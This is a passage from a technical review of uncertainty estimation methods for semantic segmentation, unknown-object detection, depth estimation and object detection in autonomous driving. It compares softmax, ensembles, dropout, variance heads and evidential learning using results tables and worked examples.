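Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (August 2026) came to almost the opposite conclusion about evidential learning in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*. They started from SAM2, a foundation model for segmentation. A foundation model is a network trained on very large and varied data, which engineers can adapt to their own task. They added a small output network, trained the result on the 19 Cityscapes classes, and compared ordinary softmax with four other methods.

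The sub-ensemble had ten output networks on top of a shared SAM2 trunk. Each training batch updated only one of the ten, to make the networks more varied. Evidential learning needed a second output network for its uncertainty, because accuracy fell drastically when one network produced both the labels and the evidence.

The table gives the results on ordinary Cityscapes images. Mean IoU is the average over the classes.

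| Method | Mean IoU | ECE | Accurate given certain | Uncertain given inaccurate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.6% | 0.95% | 92.6% | 76.2% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.76% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 203 ms |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 76.1% | 1.30% | 93.5% | 80.2% | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble, 10 heads | 74.4% | 0.65% | 96.9% | 91.7% | 315 ms |
| Evidential learning | 70.8% | 4.97% | 84.4% | 51.1% | 73 ms |

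The sub-ensemble had the best calibration and uncertainty quality, but it was slightly less accurate than softmax and took more than five times as long. Evidential learning was worst on every measure except running time. Landgraf and colleagues set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty, so about half of the pixels always count as uncertain, and a random score would flag about 50 per cent of the errors. Evidential learning flagged 51.1 per cent, hardly better than chance. Mukhoti and Gal used a different threshold, so their percentages are not directly comparable with these.

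Dropout's long running time may be avoidable. Landgraf and colleagues describe a dropout layer close to the output, so the large SAM2 trunk may need to run only once per image.

They then tested the same networks on Cityscapes images with artificial rain and fog. Each cell in the table lists the rain result first and the fog result second.

| Method | Mean IoU | ECE | Accurate given certain | Uncertain given inaccurate |
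|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 46.7% / 54.0% | 5.09% / 3.09% | 92.7% / 89.5% | 80.9% / 80.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | 49.0% / 56.5% | 0.84% / 7.46% | 93.4% / 88.5% | 83.9% / 77.4% |
| Dropout | 49.4% / 54.5% | 5.33% / 5.67% | 92.3% / 90.4% | 78.3% / 81.4% |
| Sub-ensemble | 45.7% / 51.1% | 7.07% / 4.82% | 92.7% / 93.4% | 83.2% / 89.5% |
| Evidential learning | 40.9% / 51.0% | 12.24% / 14.26% | 89.7% / 83.6% | 75.1% / 67.1% |

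Evidential learning stayed last, but the best method changed with the weather. Test-time augmentation had by far the best calibration in rain but the second worst in fog, where ordinary softmax was best calibrated. The sub-ensemble was still the best at flagging errors in fog, but test-time augmentation was slightly better in rain. Choosing the sub-ensemble for its calibration in clear weather would have given worse calibration than softmax in both rain and fog.

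On photographs of indoor rooms, ordinary softmax flagged the largest share of errors (81.3 per cent) despite having the worst calibration. Evidential learning had the second-best calibration. Landgraf and colleagues advise caution with these results because all the networks labelled the rooms poorly.

The study by Landgraf and colleagues does not directly refute Yu and colleagues, because it used an older evidential loss without Yu's changes and did not test the detection of unknown objects, where Yu's evidential networks did best. It also left out full deep ensembles, which had performed best on segmentation in the study by Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön.

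### Unknown objects on the road

A mislabelled pixel usually belongs to a known class, as when a network confuses a footpath with a road, but a pixel on a fallen mattress has no correct label among the 19 Cityscapes classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that high uncertainty means the network does not clearly favour one known label over the others, which is different from the input coming from outside the training data. A network may be uncertain whether a distant surface is road or footpath, even though it was trained extensively on both, yet confidently label a dark tyre on asphalt as road.

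Results from the BRAVO challenge, a competition for reliable segmentation, provide evidence that estimating confidence on known classes and detecting unknown objects are separate problems. In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) gave each submission one score for the accuracy of its labels and confidence estimates on known classes, and another for how well it detected unknown objects. The two scores were uncorrelated across submissions (R = −0.05).

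One team changed only the final part of a network, which turns image features into labels. With a linear layer, the network's confidence separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.923, and its AUPR for unknown objects was 0.743. With Mask2Former, a more complex design, the AUROC fell to 0.879, but the AUPR rose to 0.841. Mask2Former predicts a separate mask for each class, so a pixel can lie outside all of them, which softmax does not allow.

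General uncertainty methods have done badly at detecting unknown objects in road scenes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with two parts. The anomaly part has 100 images with unfamiliar objects, such as animals, anywhere in the scene. The obstacle part has 327 images with 388 obstacles on the road, including stuffed toys and tree stumps, and only the road area is scored.

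The table shows four of their results. "Maximised entropy" trains the network to give uncertain predictions for example objects from other photographs. The last two columns come from the obstacle part and count connected regions rather than pixels. An obstacle counts as missed if its overlap with the flagged area is 25 per cent or less.

| Method | AUPR, anomalies | AUPR, obstacles | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False regions |
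|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 28.0% | 15.7% | 255 | 1,494 |
| Dropout | 28.9% | 3.7% | 351 | 2,782 |
| Ensemble | 17.7% | 1.1% | 335 | 3,758 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 85.1% | 136 | 151 |

The ensemble, often called the gold standard for uncertainty, had the lowest AUPR in both parts. It would have had to wrongly flag 77 per cent of the road to find 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels. Maximised entropy did far better but still missed about a third of the obstacles.

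Part of the gap comes from the age of the networks. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) tried simple scores on DINOv2, a newer foundation model, and softmax entropy reached an AUPR of 42.7 per cent on obstacles. Training with example objects raised it to 81.5 per cent. Shoeb and colleagues warn that such training may overfit to the examples, and researchers know little about how the choice of examples affects the results.

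Specialised methods now score above 90 per cent on both parts of the benchmark. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) added a small branch to a segmentation network to look for unknown objects where softmax confidence is low. They compared it with other specialised methods, including PixOOD, which measures how far image features lie from those of the known classes and needs no example objects. The table shows average precision, which is essentially the same as AUPR. The last column gives results on Lost and Found, a set of German street scenes with small obstacles.

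| Method | Anomalies | Obstacles | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.6% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| UNO | 96.3% | 93.2% | 74.8% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9% | 95.3% | not reported |
| PixOOD | 68.9% | 88.9% | 93.6% |

Even among these specialised methods, the best one depends on the kind of unknown object. LARAD performs best on anomalies, but PixOOD is clearly better on the small obstacles in Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weakness there to its reliance on scene layout, which helps little with tiny, isolated objects.

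LARAD also addresses a hazard that no measure of label uncertainty can detect. A traffic cone is harmless beside the road but dangerous in the lane, and a network may label it correctly and confidently in both places. Mu and colleagues made over 6,000 training images by moving ordinary background objects onto the road. Adding these images raised average precision from 92.1 to 94.1 per cent on RoadAnomaly, another set of road scenes. LARAD still raised false alarms for a carriage and distant mountains.

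A method can also score well on a benchmark despite raising many false alarms away from the road. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) sped up PixOOD to process up to 75 images per second on a computer designed for vehicles. Their version had an average precision of 87.5 per cent on Lost and Found when they scored only the road area, as researchers usually do. This fell to 0.2 per cent when they scored the whole image, because the method flagged so many pixels outside the road.

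A vehicle could ignore alarms outside the road, but it would first have to locate the road, and an obstacle might hide the road's edge. The figure of 0.2 per cent may also be too pessimistic, because some of the apparent false alarms may be unfamiliar objects that nobody labelled. De Martino and colleagues describe the Lost and Found labels as complete, but Chan and colleagues report that the labels cover only the road and the obstacles.

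## Depth estimation

Depth estimation resembles segmentation in that the network predicts a value for every pixel and its errors tend to occur in groups of neighbouring pixels. But the values are distances, so errors vary in size, and an uncertainty method that ranks errors well in metres may rank them badly as percentages of the true distance.

The task has three common forms. A stereo system compares images from two cameras side by side. An object's shift between the images, called its disparity, gives its distance:

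Z = f B / d

Here Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the disparity in pixels. In depth completion, laser points give some of the distances, whereas monocular depth estimation has only a single image.

A single image leaves distance ambiguous because a car 1.5 m high at 20 m looks as tall as a van 3 m high at 40 m. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, explain that a network can resolve this only with prior knowledge of object sizes, shapes and scene layouts. Focal length adds another ambiguity, since doubling it makes a car at 40 m look as large as one at 20 m did before. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), early networks generalised poorly beyond their training domains. Researchers have since turned to foundation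 models.

### Errors in metres and in per cent

Depth errors usually grow with distance. For two cameras 0.5 m apart with a focal length of 800 pixels, an object at 10 m has a disparity of 40 pixels, and measuring 39 instead gives 10.3 m, an error of 0.3 m. At 50 m the disparity is only 8 pixels, and measuring 7 gives 57.1 m, an error of 7.1 m. With a single camera, overestimating an object's size by 10 per cent makes the estimated distance 10 per cent too large, which is an error of 0.5 m at 5 m but 5 m at 50 m.

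This growth affects which uncertainty method looks best. Suppose one pixel has an error of 5 m at 50 m (10 per cent) and another has an error of 1 m at 5 m (20 per cent). If a method assigns the higher uncertainty to the distant pixel, removing that pixel leaves an error of 1 m, or 20 per cent, which is the best possible result in metres but the worst in percentages. An uncertainty score equal to the predicted distance would therefore rank these two errors correctly in metres and in the wrong order in percentages.

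Depth estimation studies report errors both in metres and relative to the true distance. The root mean square error (RMSE) is in metres and depends mostly on large errors at distant points. The absolute relative error divides each error by the true distance. A third measure counts a prediction as accurate if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, so at 50 m any prediction between 40 and 62.5 m counts as accurate.

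### What a variance head learns

A variance head learns from the likelihood, the probability density that its predicted distribution gives to the true distance. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the density at the true distance y is

p(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

The training loss for variance heads is −log p(y), which equals (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ² plus a constant. For a group of pixels that the network cannot distinguish, the single variance that minimizes this loss is their mean squared error.

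Many depth networks use the Laplace distribution instead, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails:

L = |y − μ| / b + log b

The best-fitting Laplace width b for a group of similar pixels is their mean absolute error, so rare large errors affect it less than they affect a Gaussian standard deviation. Such errors are common at object edges, where a network may give a pixel on a car the distance of the building behind it. If nine pixels have errors of 1 m and one has an error of 20 m, the best-fitting Gaussian standard deviation is 6.4 m. The best-fitting Laplace width is 2.9 m, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.1 m.

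A log-normal distribution, one of the options in *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling*, suits errors that grow with distance. For a given spread output by the network, the standard deviation is a fixed percentage of the predicted distance, so a spread of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 m at 5 m and 5 m at 50 m.

All these losses compare the predicted variance with errors on the training images only, so they don't determine the variance on a very different image. There, a network can make a large error while predicting a low variance. Suppose a network has learned to judge distance by how far below the horizon a car's wheels touch the road, using a camera 1.5 m above the ground. If the camera is moved to a van roof 2 m high, the same rule gives a distance of 30 m for a car that is 40 m away. The image is as sharp as before, so nothing obvious in it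 would lead the variance head to predict a larger error.

A variance head can still react to unfamiliar images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* describes a test of an ordinary variance head that was trained on indoor rooms and then applied to street scenes. Training it for 45,000 steps instead of 26,000 made its predicted standard deviation better at separating rooms from streets, but worsened its calibration.

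A moving vehicle can also check its predictions against earlier views of the same place. In *UfM*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) combined a variance head with a measure of disagreement between successive views. On 100 indoor sequences unlike the training data, this method had 24 to 28 per cent lower calibration error than an ensemble and used 3 per cent as much energy. Streets may be harder, because other vehicles move between views and could cause disagreement even when every prediction is right.

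### Five methods on DepthAnythingV2

Landgraf and colleagues tested five uncertainty methods on DepthAnythingV2, a foundation model for depth. Its developers trained it on synthetic images with exact distances and on real images that a larger network had labelled. The methods were a variance head with the Gaussian loss, learned confidence, dropout with ten runs, a sub-ensemble with ten heads, and test-time augmentation. Learned confidence here means an extra output that can reduce the weight of a pixel's error during training but incurs a penalty for doing so.

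The researchers fine-tuned the model on four datasets: Cityscapes (street scenes), NYUv2 (indoor rooms), UseGeo (aerial photographs) and HOPE (household objects). For HOPE, they trained on almost 50,000 synthetic images and tested on 457 real ones. They also tried three sizes of encoder, the part of the network that extracts image features.

The table shows depth accuracy on Cityscapes with the smallest encoder. The running times are for the smaller NYUv2 images on an Nvidia A100 graphics card.

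| Method | RMSE | Within a factor of 1.25 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 7.14 m | 70.4% | 12.9 ms |
| Variance head | 7.74 m | 66.9% | 12.9 ms |
| Learned confidence | 7.49 m | 73.3% | 12.9 ms |
| Sub-ensemble, 10 heads | 7.71 m | 68.1% | 36.5 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 6.47 m | 57.6% | 40.0 ms |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 8.53 m | 41.7% | 128.4 ms |

The choice of unit affects even the accuracy results. Landgraf and colleagues report that test-time augmentation clearly improved depth estimates on Cityscapes. It reduced the RMSE, but with this encoder it also reduced the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth by almost 13 percentage points. The two metrics also conflict across encoder sizes in the model without uncertainty estimation. The largest encoder had a lower RMSE than the smallest (6.66 m), but only 55.8 per cent of its predictions were within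 a factor of 1.25.

The next table shows the share of inaccurate pixels that each method flagged as uncertain, again with the smallest encoder. Each method flagged pixels whose uncertainty exceeded the image's median, as in the segmentation study by Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, so random scores would flag about half of the inaccurate pixels.

| Method | Streets | Rooms | Household objects | Aerial photographs |
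|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | 70.6% | 84.6% | 57.5% | 23.7% |
| Learned confidence | 61.9% | 36.9% | 47.6% | 48.1% |
| Sub-ensemble | 65.4% | 70.4% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| Test-time augmentation | 42.1% | 60.2% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| Dropout | 52.5% | 69.2% | 56.2% | 67.2% |

Landgraf and colleagues recommend the variance head. It flagged the most errors on three of the four datasets with every encoder size and took no longer than the model without uncertainty estimation. With the largest encoder, dropout took 570 milliseconds per image, compared with 57 for the variance head.

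The variance head's failure on aerial photographs shows that the ranking of methods can change within one task. Landgraf and colleagues suggest that the large distances in these images inflated the Gaussian loss, and they did not adjust the training settings to compensate. If all distances are ten times larger, the squared errors are a hundred times larger, which inflates the loss until the predicted variances grow to match. Rescaling the distances might fix this, but the study did not test it.

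Test-time augmentation had the opposite pattern, with its worst result on streets and one of its best on aerial photographs. The vertical flip included at test time may explain this. It turns a street upside down, and training used only horizontal flips, but an aerial photograph looks natural either way up. The poor result on streets may therefore reflect the flip rather than a general weakness of the method for depth estimation.

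The recommendation covers only these five methods. The study left out full deep ensembles, which beat dropout on depth completion in the work of Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, and it did not test the methods under fog, rain or other changes in driving conditions. It also measured accuracy as a ratio, so a different method could be best for finding errors in metres.

### Training without distance labels

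Accurate distance labels require expensive sensors, so many depth networks train without labels. A self-supervised network of this kind predicts distances for one image, and the training software uses them to reconstruct that image from a second view. The difference between the reconstruction and the real image is the training loss. The second view comes from either a stereo pair, whose geometry is known, or another frame of a video. With video, a second network has to estimate how the camera moved, and the distances are correct only up to an unknown scale factor.

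Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, found that the best uncertainty method depended on which of these training signals they used. They compared 11 methods on KITTI, a dataset of German driving scenes, using the same depth network, Monodepth2, for all of them. They used laser measurements only for the final evaluation.

Without distance labels, an ordinary variance head has no distance error to learn from. One alternative predicts the size of the reconstruction error instead:

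L = F / u + log u

F is the difference between the real and reconstructed images at a pixel, and u is the predicted uncertainty. With video, F may be large because the distance is wrong or because the estimated camera motion is wrong, so u reflects both kinds of error.

Poggi and colleagues' own method, self-teaching, avoids this mixture. They trained one network in the usual self-supervised way, then trained a second network of the same design to copy the first one's distances, using the Laplace loss with those distances in place of labels. The second network's uncertainty thus concerns only distance, although it measures disagreement with the first network, which may itself be wrong.

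The table shows the sparsification error (AUSE, lower is better) for relative errors and for errors in metres. The bootstrap ensemble had eight networks, each trained on a random quarter of the data.

| Method | Video, relative | Video, metres | Stereo, relative | Stereo, metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.044 | 2.86 | 0.036 | 2.52 |
| Dropout, 8 runs | 0.065 | 2.57 | 0.103 | 6.16 |
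| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.058 | 3.98 | 0.028 | 2.29 |
| Predicted reconstruction error | 0.039 | 2.56 | 0.022 | 0.94 |
| Self-teaching | 0.030 | 2.01 | 0.022 | 1.68 |
| Ensemble with predicted reconstruction error | 0.038 | 2.45 | 0.020 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble with self-teaching | 0.029 | 1.92 | 0.023 | 1.65 |

Self-teaching was the best single method with video. With stereo, predicting the reconstruction error was best when error was measured in metres, but it tied with self-teaching on relative error. Combining either method with an ensemble usually helped a little.

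When trained on video, the bootstrap ensemble ranked errors in metres worse than a random order would. Poggi and colleagues attribute this to the unknown scale. Two networks may both predict a scene correctly except for scale, and if their scales differ by 10 per cent, they disagree at every pixel. With stereo training, the scale is known, and the ensemble did much better. Training each member on only a quarter of the data may also have worsened the ensemble's results.

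Poggi and colleagues conclude that dropout was the only sampling method to perform well when the network was trained on video. This is true when error is measured in metres, where dropout beat the horizontal flip. On relative error, dropout was no better than ranking pixels at random and clearly worse than the flip. Dropout also made the depth predictions less accurate under every training signal.

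### Uncertainties of the wrong size

AUSE measures only the order of the uncertainties, so good results in Poggi and colleagues' study do not show that the uncertainties are the right size. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, checked the size using the ratio of actual error to predicted uncertainty, scaled so that a calibrated method has a ratio of 1. On KITTI, the ratio differed from 1 for every uncertainty estimate they tested, ranging from about 0.6 to 6. The tests included estimators from Poggi's study and three systems trained with distance labels.

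The size of the uncertainty estimate matters when software combines several measurements, because the software usually weights each one by 1/σ², where σ is its estimated standard deviation. Suppose a laser measures 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a camera network predicts 24 m with a true standard deviation of 2 m. The correct combined estimate is 20.8 m. If the network outputs a standard deviation of 1 m, the software weights both equally and gets 22 m.

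Kim and Huang found that *MonoProb* (2023), a self-supervised network designed so that its uncertainty would reflect the expected error, was overconfident. Its actual errors were 1.94 times as large as predicted overall, and more than three times as large in the nearest range of distances. Overconfidence at close range is especially worrying because a car has the least time to react to nearby objects.

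Kim and Huang corrected the overall size of the uncertainties by multiplying them all by one constant, which they estimated from stereo pairs without distance labels. This brought the ratio to 0.96. But because the constant was the same for near and far pixels, the uncertainty remained too small nearby and too large in the middle distances. They then retrained the network to predict where its distances disagreed with those of a second network of a different design, and applied a constant afterward. This brought the ratio in the nearest range to 0.96 as well.

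The constant also depends on the dataset. When Kim and Huang reused the KITTI constant on nuScenes, the errors were still 1.4 times as large as predicted. An engineer would have to measure the constant again for a new camera or city, even when the depth network stays the same.

### The dispute over evidential regression

Evidential regression is meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run of the network, and depth estimation was its first large test. Amini and colleagues trained networks on indoor rooms and reported a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. On street scenes, the evidential uncertainty rose about as reliably as the other methods' did. However, streets look very different from rooms, so this is an easier test than recognising an unfamiliar street.

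*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* argues that the training loss cannot determine how much of the uncertainty belongs to the model. The network outputs four values: the predicted distance γ, and ν, α and β, which set its uncertainty. The likelihood depends on β and ν only through the width w of the predicted distribution:

w² = β(1 + ν) / (αν)

Setting ν = 0.75, α = 3 and β = 4 gives w² = 3.11, with a data variance of 2 and a model variance of 2.67. Setting ν = 3, α = 3 and β = 7 gives the same w², but a data variance of 3.5 and a model variance of 1.17. Both sets fit every possible true distance equally well, so we could not tell which split is correct from any amount of data.

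Amini and colleagues' penalty on evidence does not settle how to split the variance between the model and the data. It favours small values of ν whenever the prediction has any error. As ν approaches zero, with the width fixed and α fixed at 3, the model's share of the variance approaches the full 4.67 and the data's share approaches zero.

Training stops before ν reaches zero, and the paper found that ν depends largely on how quickly the network learns each part of the data. In an artificial test with a constant noise level of 3, the nominal data uncertainty peaked at only about 0.7. On the indoor depth images, the nominal model uncertainty was almost the same as w, which is closer to a measure of data uncertainty.

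*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extended the criticism to a wide range of evidential methods and concluded that their model uncertainties are meaningful only relative to one another. A higher value may indicate a less familiar image, but a model variance of 4 m² does not mean that the network's lack of knowledge contributes a standard deviation of 2 m. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) repeats the related concern that model uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data.

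*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a loss term for cases in which very high uncertainty almost stops the network from learning. The added term restored learning on indoor depth images. This makes training more reliable but does not show that the resulting values measure model uncertainty.

Liu, Gao and colleagues come closest to a theoretical reply in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026). They point out that an evidential network has only one set of weights, so it does not represent uncertainty about them. They interpret its output as distributional uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the right probabilities for a particular input, and accept that it need not shrink to zero with more data. This gives the output a clearer meaning but concedes the critics' main point. They also developed the theory for classification, so it does not resolve the ambiguity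 between β and ν in depth estimation.

Rival methods are also poorly understood. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) notes that, for ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential methods, researchers still do not know which sources of model uncertainty each one captures.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* criticizes evidential regression but still calls it highly valuable when high uncertainty simply leads the system to reject a prediction and hand over to a human, because the exact uncertainty value then matters less. Software that weights camera distance estimates against laser measurements needs the exact value, so developers would first have to check it against measured errors.

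## Object detection

When a depth network runs ten times on the same image, it gives ten distances for each pixel, and their spread is easy to calculate. An object detector gives ten lists of boxes, which may differ in length and do not show which boxes belong to the same object. Methods built for one output per input therefore need extra steps to work on detection, such as matching boxes across runs, and these steps change the resulting uncertainty estimate.

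A detector has to determine whether an object exists, what it is and where it is. Each can be uncertain while the others are not. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked car may be clearly recognizable as a person, though the position of the bounding box's lower edge is uncertain. A van with a sharp outline may be easy to locate but hard to distinguish from a small truck.

Most detectors first produce far more boxes than there are objects. *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025) used YOLO11n, a small detector that outputs 8,400 raw boxes per image, each with four position values and a score for each of 80 classes. The software discards boxes with low scores and then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set limit, and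 repeats this with the remaining boxes. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), as in segmentation.

Deleting duplicate and low-scoring boxes discards information about uncertainty. The spread of the duplicates may indicate how precisely the network located the object, and a low-scoring box may be the only trace of an object that the network nearly found. Unfamiliar kinds of objects are a particular risk. Hammam (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* that a network may either miss them or give them a familiar label with high certainty.

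### Matching and merging boxes

Suppose an ensemble of three networks processes an image of one pedestrian. Network A outputs a box from pixel 100 to 140 horizontally and from 50 to 150 vertically, with a score of 0.9. Network B outputs a box of the same size, 8 pixels further right and 4 pixels lower, with a score of 0.7. Network C outputs no box.

The software first checks whether A and B detected the same person. Their boxes share 3,072 pixels and together cover 4,928, so the IoU is 0.62. If the matching rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the boxes match. Their average then runs from 104 to 144 horizontally and from 52 to 152 vertically. The left and right edges each have a variance of 16, and the top and bottom edges each have a variance of 4. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, Mielke (2025) averages the four variances to measure model uncertainty about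 position. Here the average is 10, or a standard deviation of about 3 pixels.

Under a stricter rule that requires an IoU of 0.7, the same two boxes overlap too little to be matched, so they count as two pedestrians, each found by one network. A single box has no spread, so the estimated model uncertainty about position falls to zero for both, even though the networks disagree.

The missing box from network C is another problem, because it is evidence that there may be no pedestrian. The software can ignore C, count it as a score of 0, or look for a raw box that C discarded. The table shows the effect of each choice, assuming C had a raw box with a score of 0.2. Entropy and mutual information are calculated over two outcomes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", so the maximum entropy is 0.69.

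| Treatment of network C | Average score | Total uncertainty (entropy) | Model uncertainty (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Counted as 0 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Raw score of 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

For the same three networks and image, the model uncertainty is almost twelve times higher if the software counts C as 0 than if it ignores C. Using the raw score keeps the most information, but then the software has to merge boxes before it discards any.

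Some systems also keep an object only if a minimum share of the networks detect it. Two of the three networks found the pedestrian, so it stays in the merged output if the minimum is one half, but a minimum of 70 per cent would remove it despite the scores of 0.9 and 0.7.

Researchers use very different rules for matching boxes. Mielke chose an IoU threshold of 0.5, while Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) used 0.9 in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. At 0.9, two boxes 40 pixels wide do not match if one is shifted sideways by more than about 2 pixels. Mielke found that the matching rule hardly affected data uncertainty, which each network estimates for its own boxes, but affected model uncertainty more.

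The order of matching can also affect the result. Mielke's software avoids this by grouping all boxes linked by a chain of overlaps. In a crowd, however, a badly placed box between two people could link their boxes, and the software would treat both people as one. The group would then have a large spread in position because of the matching rather than uncertainty about where either person stands.

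### Detection in laser scans

Feng's group began with laser scans, adding dropout and variance heads in 2018 to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. Only the last part of the network contained dropout, so only that part had to run repeatedly. The group's next detector kept the variance heads but omitted dropout to save time. For a third detector, in 2019, the group measured expected calibration error as well as detection accuracy. This detector's uncertainties were poorly calibrated, as the survey by Arnez and colleagues mentions, and the group had to correct them after training.

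The first two papers evaluated detection accuracy, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Replacing dropout with variance heads made the detector faster, but these results do not show that it improved the uncertainty estimates.

Uncertainty results from laser scans may not apply to cameras. In their 2020 review, Feng and colleagues compared data uncertainty for cars in the KITTI dataset. The laser detector's uncertainty about the bounding box had a correlation of 0.55 with the car's distance and 0.13 with how much of the car was hidden. For the camera detector, the correlations were 0.09 with distance and 0.49 with how much was hidden. Laser points become sparse with distance, whereas a car's edges disappear from a camera image when something stands in front of it. The detectors' tasks also differed, since the laser detector located cars on a map seen from above and the camera detector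 located them in the image.

### What average precision leaves out

Researchers usually evaluate detectors by average precision. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, for example 0.5. Lowering the minimum score adds detections, which usually raises recall (the share of objects found) and lowers precision (the share of detections that are correct). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the classes.

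Mean average precision (mAP) does not take into account the predicted uncertainty of a box's position. Two detectors that output the same boxes and scores have the same mAP, even if one gives every edge a standard deviation of 1 pixel and the other 100 pixels. Feng and colleagues found that most studies of uncertainty in detection nevertheless reported only mAP. Researchers still commonly measure the benefit of uncertainty this way. For example, *CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to weight camera, laser and radar data, and reports a relative gain of 2.99 per cent in average precision over the best competing uncertainty method when sensors are degraded.

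Probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which Hall and colleagues introduced, includes the uncertainty of both the label and the position. It pairs each true object with at most one detection and gives each pair a quality q:

q = √(label quality × spatial quality)

PDQ = Σ q / (N_TP + N_FP + N_FN)

Label quality is the probability the detector assigns to the true class. Spatial quality is high if the predicted distribution of the box's corners assigns high probability to the object's pixels and low probability to the pixels around it. N_TP is the number of detections paired with an object, N_FP is the number of detections without one, and N_FN is the number of missed objects.

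Suppose a detector finds one pedestrian with a label quality of 0.9 and a spatial quality of 0.4, misses a second pedestrian, and draws one box around empty road. The quality of the match is the geometric mean of the two scores, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Dividing by the total of one match, one miss and one false detection gives a PDQ of 0.6/3 = 0.2. A box that is 5 pixels off scores better under PDQ with a predicted standard deviation of 5 pixels than with one of 0.5, but its average precision would be the same either way.

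PDQ also has weaknesses. It uses a single minimum score, so the result depends on which detections the researcher filters out beforehand. It assumes that box corners are normally distributed, and it works only for boxes in images, not for three-dimensional boxes from laser scans. Feng and colleagues also point out that PDQ is not a proper scoring rule, and recommend reporting NLL and calibration errors as well.

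### Eight methods on one camera detector

Feng and colleagues compared eight methods on RetinaNet, a camera-based detector. They trained all of them on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes, to detect seven classes such as cars, people and bicycles.

"Redundant boxes" in the table refers to measuring the spread of the boxes that NMS would delete. "Bayesian merging" combines the overlapping boxes into one instead of keeping only the best. The dropout methods used ten runs. All variance heads predicted variance for both the class scores and the box. The NLL columns cover only correct detections with an IoU above 0.7.

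| Method | mAP | PDQ | NLL, labels | NLL, boxes | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | 28.6% | – | 0.70 | – | 22.0 |
| Redundant boxes | 26.9% | 18.4% | 0.91 | 2,421.7 | 15.2 |
| Dropout, no variance head | 28.1% | 18.2% | 0.69 | 2,806.5 | 2.5 |
| Variance head | 28.5% | 33.3% | 0.70 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Variance head, dropout | 27.5% | 32.3% | 0.74 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| Variance head, Bayesian merging | 28.7% | 36.6% | 0.70 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
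| Variance head, Bayesian merging, dropout | 27.6% | 36.0% | 0.75 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Ensemble of 5 with variance heads, merged before NMS | 29.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble of 5 with variance heads, merged after NMS | 29.2% | 32.5% | 0.69 | 15.2 | 3.4 |

All the methods were within 2 percentage points of the unmodified detector's mAP, but their box NLLs differed by a factor of more than 200. The two methods without a variance head estimated position uncertainty only from the spread of similar boxes, and that spread can be far too small. If an edge is 5 pixels off and its predicted standard deviation is 0.1 pixels, that edge alone adds about 1,250 to the NLL.

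Within this single task, a variance head was thus essential for the boxes but added almost nothing for the labels, where ordinary softmax had the same NLL of 0.70. An engineer who chose a method by its label scores would have no reason to prefer a variance head, even though the box scores leave little doubt that one is needed.

Bayesian merging improved the boxes further but reduced speed by about a third. It was also the only approach whose position uncertainty clearly helped separate correct detections from false ones. Feng and colleagues measured this by the minimum uncertainty error, the lowest error rate that any single uncertainty threshold can achieve in separating the two. A random score has an error of 0.5, and every method without Bayesian merging had an error of about 0.48 or more.

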